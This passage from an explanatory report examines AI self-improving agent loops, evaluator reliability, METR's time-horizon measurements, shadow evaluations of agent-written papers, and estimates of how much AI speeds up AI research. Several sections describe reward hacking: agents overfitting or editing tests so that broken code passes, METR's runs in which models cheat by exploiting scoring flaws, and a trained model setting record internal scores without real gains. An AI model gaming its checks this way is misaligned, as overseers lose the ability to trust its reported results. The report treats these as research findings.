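These numbers are for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from open-source projects. In step 2, the probability of choosing an agent is proportional to its weight *w*:

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks that the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice that of a childless agent that solves 20% of the tasks. The search therefore sometimes returns to weaker agents, in case one of them produces better descendants.

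Over the 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The best open-source agent that people had built by hand around a version of the same model solved 51% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, made several attempts at each problem, and used another model call to choose the best attempt. The winning agent on SWE-bench also checked whether its solution had changed anything other than test files.

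All of these changes are to the harness. Claude's weights stayed the same, and the agents could not alter the benchmarks or the rules of the search. The gains varied between models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the evolved harness raised its SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. The harness evolved for Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%, perhaps because the stronger model needed it less.

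### Does a better agent make better improvements?

To separate the effect of recursion from that of ordinary search, Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which the original agent made every modification. Improvements in coding therefore could not make later modifications better. The best score on SWE-bench was still 39%. On a 50-task sample from Polyglot, it was 28%, compared with 38% for the full system.

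| | Start | Original agent makes every change | Each agent modifies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20% | 39% | 50% |
| Polyglot sample | 14% | 28% | 38% |

On SWE-bench, the full version gained 30 points and the version without recursion gained 19. The 11-point difference is a rough estimate of what the agents contributed by becoming better improvers. Self-modification also produced fewer broken agents, with 51% of the child agents able to edit code, compared with 32.5% in the version without recursion. But the full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 without recursion, so a comparison at equal cost might show a smaller advantage.

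Keeping the archive mattered more. Without it, the system always modified its latest working version and reached only 23% on SWE-bench, because a bad change hampered later changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has an advantage because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task. An agent that became better at reviewing research papers would not necessarily become better at rewriting its own code. People also wrote the step 3 instructions for finding weaknesses, and the agents could not change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that part editable too, so that the system could improve how it looks for improvements.

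The researchers let the system work on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. It developed a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track which changes had helped. The researchers then transferred the improvers to a new task, grading solutions to math problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and froze them so that only the grader could change. After 50 rounds, the median gain in score was 0.63 with a transferred improver and 0.0 with the original one. Transferring only the improver gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the agent that performed the task.

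This is the clearest published evidence that a system can learn to improve and use that skill elsewhere. But the scores may exaggerate the difference in skill. The original grader initially scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.62 gain may have come from fixing the format.

The gains levelled off in a longer run. Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds. Systems with earlier experience improved faster at first, but their final score of 0.64 was not significantly different from the 0.61 reached by systems without it. Another 200 rounds, starting from a good human-designed grader, raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%. The researchers caution that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

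*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while it works on a problem. *Predict Before You Modify* (October 2026), a follow-up to Hyperagents, keeps Hyperagents' fixed rule for choosing parents and its fixed ways of scoring agents.

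Editing a harness has become much cheaper. Schmid describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 working on a harness for the Chinese model Kimi K3. With the new harness, the model solved 79 of 89 benchmark tasks, up from 69. This shows that the method is now practical, but nobody measured whether the new harness was better at finding the next improvement.

### Why the evaluator limits the loop

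All these systems make many poor proposals, so they depend on a test that can reject the bad ones. Good tests exist for code, mathematics and speed because a computer can run a program, check a formal proof or time a calculation in seconds, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proposal looks.

A judge's small error rate matters because good proposals are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are real improvements. A judge that accepts 90% of the good proposals and only 5% of the bad ones will keep 9 real improvements and about 50 useless or harmful changes. The bad changes will make up more than four-fifths of what the loop keeps, and later rounds will build on them. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof would keep only the real improvements.

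Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in roughly this order of reliability:

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Covers few tasks |
| Running the result | Software tests, timings, benchmark scores | Misses whatever the tests leave out |
| Learned judge | A model that grades essays | Shares the limits and biases of its training |
| The model's own confidence | Agreement among its answers | Can be confidently wrong |

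Across the papers in the survey, stronger self-improvement tends to go with more reliable evaluators, though the survey presents this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. Results from tasks without an easy test also fit the pattern. One benchmark cited in the survey tested whether agents did better with written guides to a task, known as skills. Guides written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models produced no measurable gain. In another study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording what they already had. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

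A flawed evaluator can also lead the loop to keep bad changes, because the search favours anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the system. An agent may overfit to its test tasks, exploit a bug in the tests, or edit a test so that broken code passes. When the judge is a learned model, optimisation improves the answers at first, but if it continues for long enough, their quality falls while the score keeps rising. These problems are worse when changes persist, because every later version inherits them.

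Tests that a model writes for itself have a related problem. If the model misunderstands a task, it may make the same mistake in the program and the test, and the faulty program will pass.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnosed the agents' weaknesses could read SWE-bench's private tests, so it could have suggested changes that hard-coded the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modifications and found no sign of this. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the search hadn't used Polyglot. This is good evidence that most of the improvement was real.

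For similar reasons, Schmid argues that the agent and its evaluator must stay separate for now. He would reserve the term "recursive" for a system that makes its own tests harder without gaining the ability to game them, and he knows of no public system that does so. His definition is stricter than necessary, because a system can become a better improver under a fixed test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did to some extent. But a fixed test limits how long this can continue, because an agent that passes every task gets no further guidance from it.

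### Can the evaluator improve as well?

Optimists reply that evaluators are also products of AI research, so the same methods can improve them. Chen and colleagues found at least five groups that independently arrived at a version of this idea in 2026. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its agents and their evaluators together, so the standard rises as the agents improve. Self-Trained Verification trains the model that checks answers, in the hope that a better checker will improve everything that depends on it.

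The strongest example is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched training runs and chose what to keep, all without human involvement. It placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

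Partway through, the system's internal measure of progress became unreliable, as new versions of the model set record scores on it without doing any better on the external target. The system detected the discrepancy and began to treat a very high internal score as a reason to reject a version. This corrected a flaw in its own evaluator, and many researchers regard such flaws as the main obstacle to longer self-improvement loops.

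The system could do so because it had an external score for comparison, which people had chosen and it could not replace. If both measures had been wrong in the same way, the system would have had no way to detect the error. An evaluator that learns only from the agent it judges has the same weakness as a self-rewarding model, even if the evaluator and the agent have separate weights.

Theoretical work supports the need for outside information. One result that Chen and colleagues discuss implies that training on self-generated data degrades a model if the share of outside information eventually falls to zero. Companies can avoid that condition by running new experiments, collecting data and checking whether customers' software works. Nobody has established how much outside checking a loop needs in practice.

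In AI research, the outside check is often a larger training run. Autoresearch could score an edit in minutes on a small model, but only about 3% of its experiments yielded a change that held up elsewhere. A company using this method to improve its largest models would have to pay for much bigger runs to learn which of the small-model improvements were real.

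## How far can an AI agent carry a research project without people?

Autoresearch repeats one step that a person designed, and after every round it uses a fixed measure of error to decide whether to keep the change. Most research projects have no such measure. Someone has to turn a broad question into experiments, notice when an approach has failed and decide when the evidence is good enough. Agents can now do some of this work for days at a time, but they do some parts much better than others, so the length of task they can complete is a poor guide to whether they could run a project.

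### What separates a tool from an independent agent

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while turning a model into an agent changes how people run it, so the same model can be both fine-tuned and an agent. It is more useful to compare AI systems by how much of the work they leave to the user. The classifier that Meta trained to find good text for Llama 3 was a tool that scored documents, and Meta's staff did the rest. An AI acting as an independent researcher would do nearly everything that the staff did.

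| Question | Fine-tuned tool | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user, for every use | The researcher, within a broad aim |
| Who notices a failure? | The user | The researcher, even when the whole approach is wrong |
| Who judges the result? | The user, or a test chosen in advance | The researcher, and then other experts |
| How long does the work stay on course? | For one output | For months |
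| What carries over to the next project? | Nothing, unless someone retrains the model | Knowledge and skill |

Today's agents fall between these columns. People give them their goals, but they can find and fix many failures themselves. They keep little of what they learn. An agent can write notes and read them later, but its weights stay the same, so the notes help only if the model can use them well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept notes on their lessons from a complex board game. After 30 trials they played no better. A company can train its next model on records of an agent's work, but the agent that did the work doesn't learn from that training.

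### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure of how long an agent can stay on course is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

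1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates.
2. It runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
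4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

According to the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except the last, which comes from METR's spring 2026 measurements.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
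|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The most recent estimates are the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few failures for estimating an upper limit. For Mythos Preview, METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Such errors are far too small to explain the rise since GPT-4, but they make the speed of the latest increase uncertain.

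A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An experienced employee would also need less time than the people METR measures, who are professionals but start without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

The tasks also differ from ordinary work. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, argues that they are too contrived for the benchmark to reveal much of anything about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It draws on METR's own list of differences: software can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole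 result instead of running an automatic test. Witkin's conclusion goes too far, since a rise from minutes to many hours on self-contained programming tasks is a real gain in ability. Research includes many such tasks, but also other kinds of work.

### What the 80% horizon reveals about failure

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. Estimates range from about three hours to the four hours given in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Some drop is inevitable because longer tasks offer more opportunities to go wrong. A simple model shows how large the drop would be if that were the only reason.

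Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

At *t* = *h*, *p* is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32*h*, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon is lower, and the real gap may be larger because 16 hours is a minimum for its 50% horizon.

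The pattern is clearer in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The simple model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

The shortfall suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. A model that could not do one task in five, however short, would have an 80% horizon close to zero, even if it completed most of the others at any length. METR's results for GPT-5, which then had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, fit this explanation. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random slips spread evenly over the work, almost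 all of these tasks would have had mixed results.

Whether an agent's failures are random or consistent affects how much people can delegate. If failures were random, an agent that completes a task half the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 88% of the time. But GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks, and with that pattern, more attempts would not solve them. A team that knows which tasks an agent always completes can delegate those with far more confidence than a 50% average suggests.

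Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the claims made for large language models, objects that success half the time is too low a bar. He is surely right about unsupervised work, because nobody would leave an expensive training run to an agent that fails half the time. Under the simple model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and the pattern of failures suggests that the real value would be lower. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates.

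How much the low bar matters depends on how quickly and reliably the agent's work can be checked. An agent that succeeds half the time is valuable if a test takes seconds and catches every failure, and the program searches described earlier worked with much lower success rates. The same agent may save no time if a person needs a day to check whether an analysis is sound.

Agents are harder to score when they cheat by exploiting flaws in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. It gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. A single published horizon depends on this choice, especially when the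 model cheats often.

### Research tasks with a score

Agents have made their most striking progress on research tasks where a program measures the result. Anthropic repeatedly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model. The best speed-up rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in a year. Timing the code shows how well the agent did, so nobody needs to judge whether its ideas are interesting.

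A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code is far from its best. METR tested what agents can do when people have already found most of the improvements, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had set 82 successive records since May 2024, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. METR started six models from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 per run on its own operation and on experiments.

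The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that people had spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon" for every model, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. These horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

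METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimate of the effort behind each record. The gains were small, but the contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas could in principle go into the project. He found many of them unoriginal, though he singled out one of GPT-5.5's optimisations for praise. Prime Intellect's success after 10,000 trials suggests that many attempts can partly make up for a lack of originality when a program can score each one.

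The same approach works for some safety research. Wen and co-authors, whom Kirgis and colleagues cite, had agents work in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents' methods did better than those from a limited human effort on the same problem. The work was long and difficult, but people had already chosen a number to improve, the performance of the resulting model. The agents could improve it without having to determine whether it was the right measure, or whether success in the experiment would carry over to a system that might deceive its supervisors.

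### An open research question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what agents do when a problem has no numerical score to improve. Researchers had previously sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. One system, AI Scientist-v2, submitted three manuscripts to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers are overstretched and inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted.

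The researchers devised what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked people who had written the originals to grade the agents' papers as they would any other submission. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the judges had spent months on the same questions.

One question, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records, and how to detect when new data differ too much from the data the model started with.

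Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for AI chips, its own computer and access to the web. It could start other agents to help, and could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. The organisers fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for clearer rewrites of both papers, but gave no help with the research.

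The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, rented chips, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. They didn't get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, although before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected them to.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1.

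| Stage | What the agents did well | Where they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forming ideas | Proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own early ones | Found no good replacements when these failed |
| Running experiments | Managed the chips, code and data without help | Used small, artificial or hand-picked datasets |
| Reacting to criticism | Obtained reviews that found many of the real flaws | Added caveats and kept the same approach |
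| Managing the project | Kept logs and could check time and spending at any moment | Left most of the budget unused and broke the page limit |

The work on tables shows how an agent with good engineering skills can reach a bad conclusion. The agent looked inside the prediction model for signals that might reveal a change in the data. It tried six approaches and rejected all of them within the first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never changed direction again, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a handful of signals is weak evidence about all the signals one might try.

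The agent studying personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but stopped after five, when its first method gave some positive results. It then spent days testing that method. One test, a fair comparison with a rival technique, overturned the main claim of its paper. The agent reported this result honestly, but it had already dropped the other methods it had planned to try.

More accurate criticism alone would not have rescued the projects. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents treated every complaint as equally important. They narrowed their claims until the papers were accurate but dull. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work the experts rejected outright.

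Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, a developer could use AI reviewers to score agents' attempts in reinforcement learning, and the agents might get better at producing research. But the experiment can't establish that the reviewers had good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

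### How much weight can two papers bear?

The expert judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches. Several of the organisers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they say this could have affected both the design and the interpretation. The organisers published the reviews, along with the paper and detailed logs from one of the two runs, so others can check. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the scores, because the agents' own reviewer had made many of the same objections as the judges.

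A worse problem is that there was no human comparison. The human researchers had worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject. The agents also had to submit something, so they couldn't report that they had found no answer. But lack of time doesn't explain why the agents gave up on their best ideas within hours and finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

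To test whether a better harness or a newer model would do better, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Whenever the agent stopped early, the harness sent it a review and restarted it. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, an improvement on Claude's mostly artificial examples, but its experiments were still too small and its contribution was not new. It also managed its budget badly, in the opposite way from Claude, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. Few of METR's tasks involve managing a limited resource, so a long time horizon would not have predicted either agent's poor budgeting.

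Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers without extended reasoning, so the ability to write them does improve with better models and more computing. But even with full reasoning, it made the same basic mistakes. After the trial runs, the organisers asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them addressed the main problems.

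Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Until then, the experiment is good evidence about mid-2026 agents but weak evidence about their successors. Some practitioners think failures like these happen because language models lack certain abilities altogether, but the researchers themselves disagree about whether the cause was poor judgement, lack of creativity or fixation on an early idea.

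It is also unclear how much AI progress needs this kind of research. A company can improve its models without producing NeurIPS papers, and many of its gains come from tuning against a known score, which agents do well. If most progress comes that way, agents could contribute a great deal even if they fail every shadow evaluation. Their failures matter more than their engineering skill if progress depends on occasional new ideas that nobody can score in advance.

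### OpenAI's automated research intern

Companies can observe agents doing the work that goes into their models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this OpenAI means an AI that people direct and that can handle clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

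Under the definition, people still set the goal and make the final judgement, much as they do in the work that Claude "leads" on Anthropic's automation index. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. The agents were much more useful for troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

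Over the six months to July, the agents also needed a person to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The count doesn't distinguish a brief hint from a correction that saved the whole task, but in either case someone had to be following the work closely enough to see that it needed help.

In November, OpenAI published success rates for agents working on their own, in an update that is also part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* series.

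| Human time for the task | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that part of the gain may come from a change in the tasks researchers chose to delegate. People learn what an agent is good at and stop giving it other tasks, which raises its success rate even if its ability stays the same. They may also give it harder work as they come to trust it, which lowers its success rate.

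These figures give "intern" a precise but modest meaning. An agent that can sometimes do a task worth several days of human work, with help, still fails about two-thirds of the time on a full day's work without it. The success rate also varies with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
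| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for serving models | 25% |

The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* and cover August to October. Watching a training run means comparing measurements with their expected values, so the agent can recognise most failures. Launching a run requires many correct choices, and an error may appear only after the run has started. Code for serving models has to work inside a large existing system, which METR's self-contained tasks don't require. TechRadar also reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

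### Naam's reading of the same data

Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmark charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that on real tasks inside AI companies, agents reach 80% success only on work that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's horizons to the models in use gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations had predicted.

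His data have a great advantage over METR's because they come from the work AI would have to automate to build its successor. But the two sets of hours measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The rest could easily be due to the messiness of real work, which METR has found lowers success rates.

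The 80% threshold also makes agents look especially weak when their ability is uneven. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon was probably around two hours, about eight times the 16 minutes that Naam gives for 80%. The pattern is similar in METR's data. A company can still use uneven agents by assigning them to monitor training runs, where they succeed nearly four times in five, and keeping engineers on the serving code.

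Naam's reading is still the better guide to how agents would do if left alone with a whole project. A project consists of many linked tasks of different kinds, and an undetected failure in any of them can ruin the rest. If a project had ten tasks and an agent completed each correctly 80% of the time, with independent failures and no one checking, the agent would complete the whole project correctly about 11% of the time. An agent that noticed its own failures and went back to fix them could do far better, but the agents in the shadow evaluations were worst at going back.

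Newer models are still inconsistent. In ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. The tasks involve emails, calendars and receipts, so the results are only indirect evidence about research.

There are early signs that AI is starting to contribute to the central ideas in research, where people have relied on it least. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those working on pretraining credited people with every central idea and said models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights,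 and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

These are a small group's recollections, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a conversation. A person was also there to recognise which of Codex's suggestions were worth trying. Some researchers said agents still lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close review before anyone scaled it up. One researcher, however, had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

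## How much faster does AI make AI research?

Some researchers struggle to say how much time AI saves them. Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 range from about twofold to about twelvefold. Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure how fast people feel they work, others how much the company produces, and others how fast its models improve.

| Quantity | How people measure it | Recent figure for Anthropic |
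|---|---|---|
| A worker's uplift | Staff estimate how much more they get done with AI | About 12 times |
| The company's output | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with earlier years | 8 times |
| Acceleration of capability progress | Growth in the models' benchmark scores, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times |

Gains from AI can shrink at each step between faster coding and faster research. An engineer who codes faster may write code the research didn't need, and a company that runs more experiments may learn little from the extra ones. The acceleration of research is harder for outsiders to check than coding speed or the number of experiments.

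### Why people misjudge their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that showed how unreliable people's impressions of their own speed can be. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. This stopped them from saving the easiest tasks for AI, so a clear difference in time would show the effect of the tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

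| | Change in completion time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers expected | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| What METR measured | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

The developers in METR's study were slower with AI but still thought it had saved them time. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had been even more optimistic than the developers, predicting time savings of almost 40%.

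The slowdown result is out of date because the tools were much weaker than today's agents. The developers also knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add. But their misperception is still relevant to later surveys. A task that felt like 80 minutes took 119, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) estimated that software developers from its first trial now finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. By then it was hard to run a fair trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. AI companies would also struggle to find a control group among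 staff who use agents all day.

### What staff say about their own uplift

Without trials, companies have mostly asked their employees how much AI helps. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to Claude, mainly the tedious parts (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). If that work had taken a fifth of their time, delegating it would have let them do at most a quarter more of their other work. Partial help with that other work would have added to the gain.

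Later self-reports were much higher. *wunan's Shortform* relays a post that cites a system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes with a new model, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3. The mean is higher because a few people gave very high answers. One commenter rejected the figures, noting that the developers in METR's trial had overestimated their gains. METR raised a similar objection to the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

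The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which Anthropic's employees used emoji reactions to estimate their productivity with the company's most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that the average was double what staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

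Overestimation on the scale of the 2025 trial would not fully explain the gap between 12 and 1.9, since dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves an uplift of 8. The respondents may also have been estimating their speedup on particular tasks rather than on research as a whole. An engineer who finishes a day's coding in 40 minutes has done that task 12 times faster, but may spend the rest of the day in meetings, reading results or waiting for a training run.

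Cotra compares a true tenfold uplift to a researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinking, reading and talking ten times faster as well as coding faster. She warns against picturing a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. People clicking on an emoji probably didn't have such a strict definition in mind. Cotra still takes the polls fairly seriously, since she calculates that AI would have to raise researchers' labour about tenfold to double the pace of capability progress.

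### What eight times as much code implies

Code is easier to measure than productivity, so Kwa (2026) tried to use the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much more productive AI had made researchers. He concluded that if each line of code was as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the typical researcher's effective output. This held in every economic model he tried.

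A standard model shows how the inference works. Suppose research output *R* depends on code *C* and on all other work *N*:

*R* = *C*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of working time that goes into coding. In this model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, but each line contributes less than the one before. If *a* is one half and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If *a* is one quarter, output rises by a factor of about 1.7.

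The result also depends on how much of the code helps the research. If half of it adds nothing, useful code has risen fourfold and output has only doubled when *a* is one half. If three-quarters of it adds nothing, output has risen by a factor of 1.4. A reader who replied to Kwa described something similar in product development, where their team could test more ideas because code had become easier to produce, but found good ones about as often as before.

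Research at Anthropic may have changed in a similar way. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days. With AI's help, they now try far more of them. If researchers had been choosing sensibly, the experiments they skipped were on average less promising than those they ran. Running those as well would produce more discoveries, but fewer per experiment. A company's output can therefore rise greatly without its models improving nearly as fast.

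### What METR examined at Anthropic

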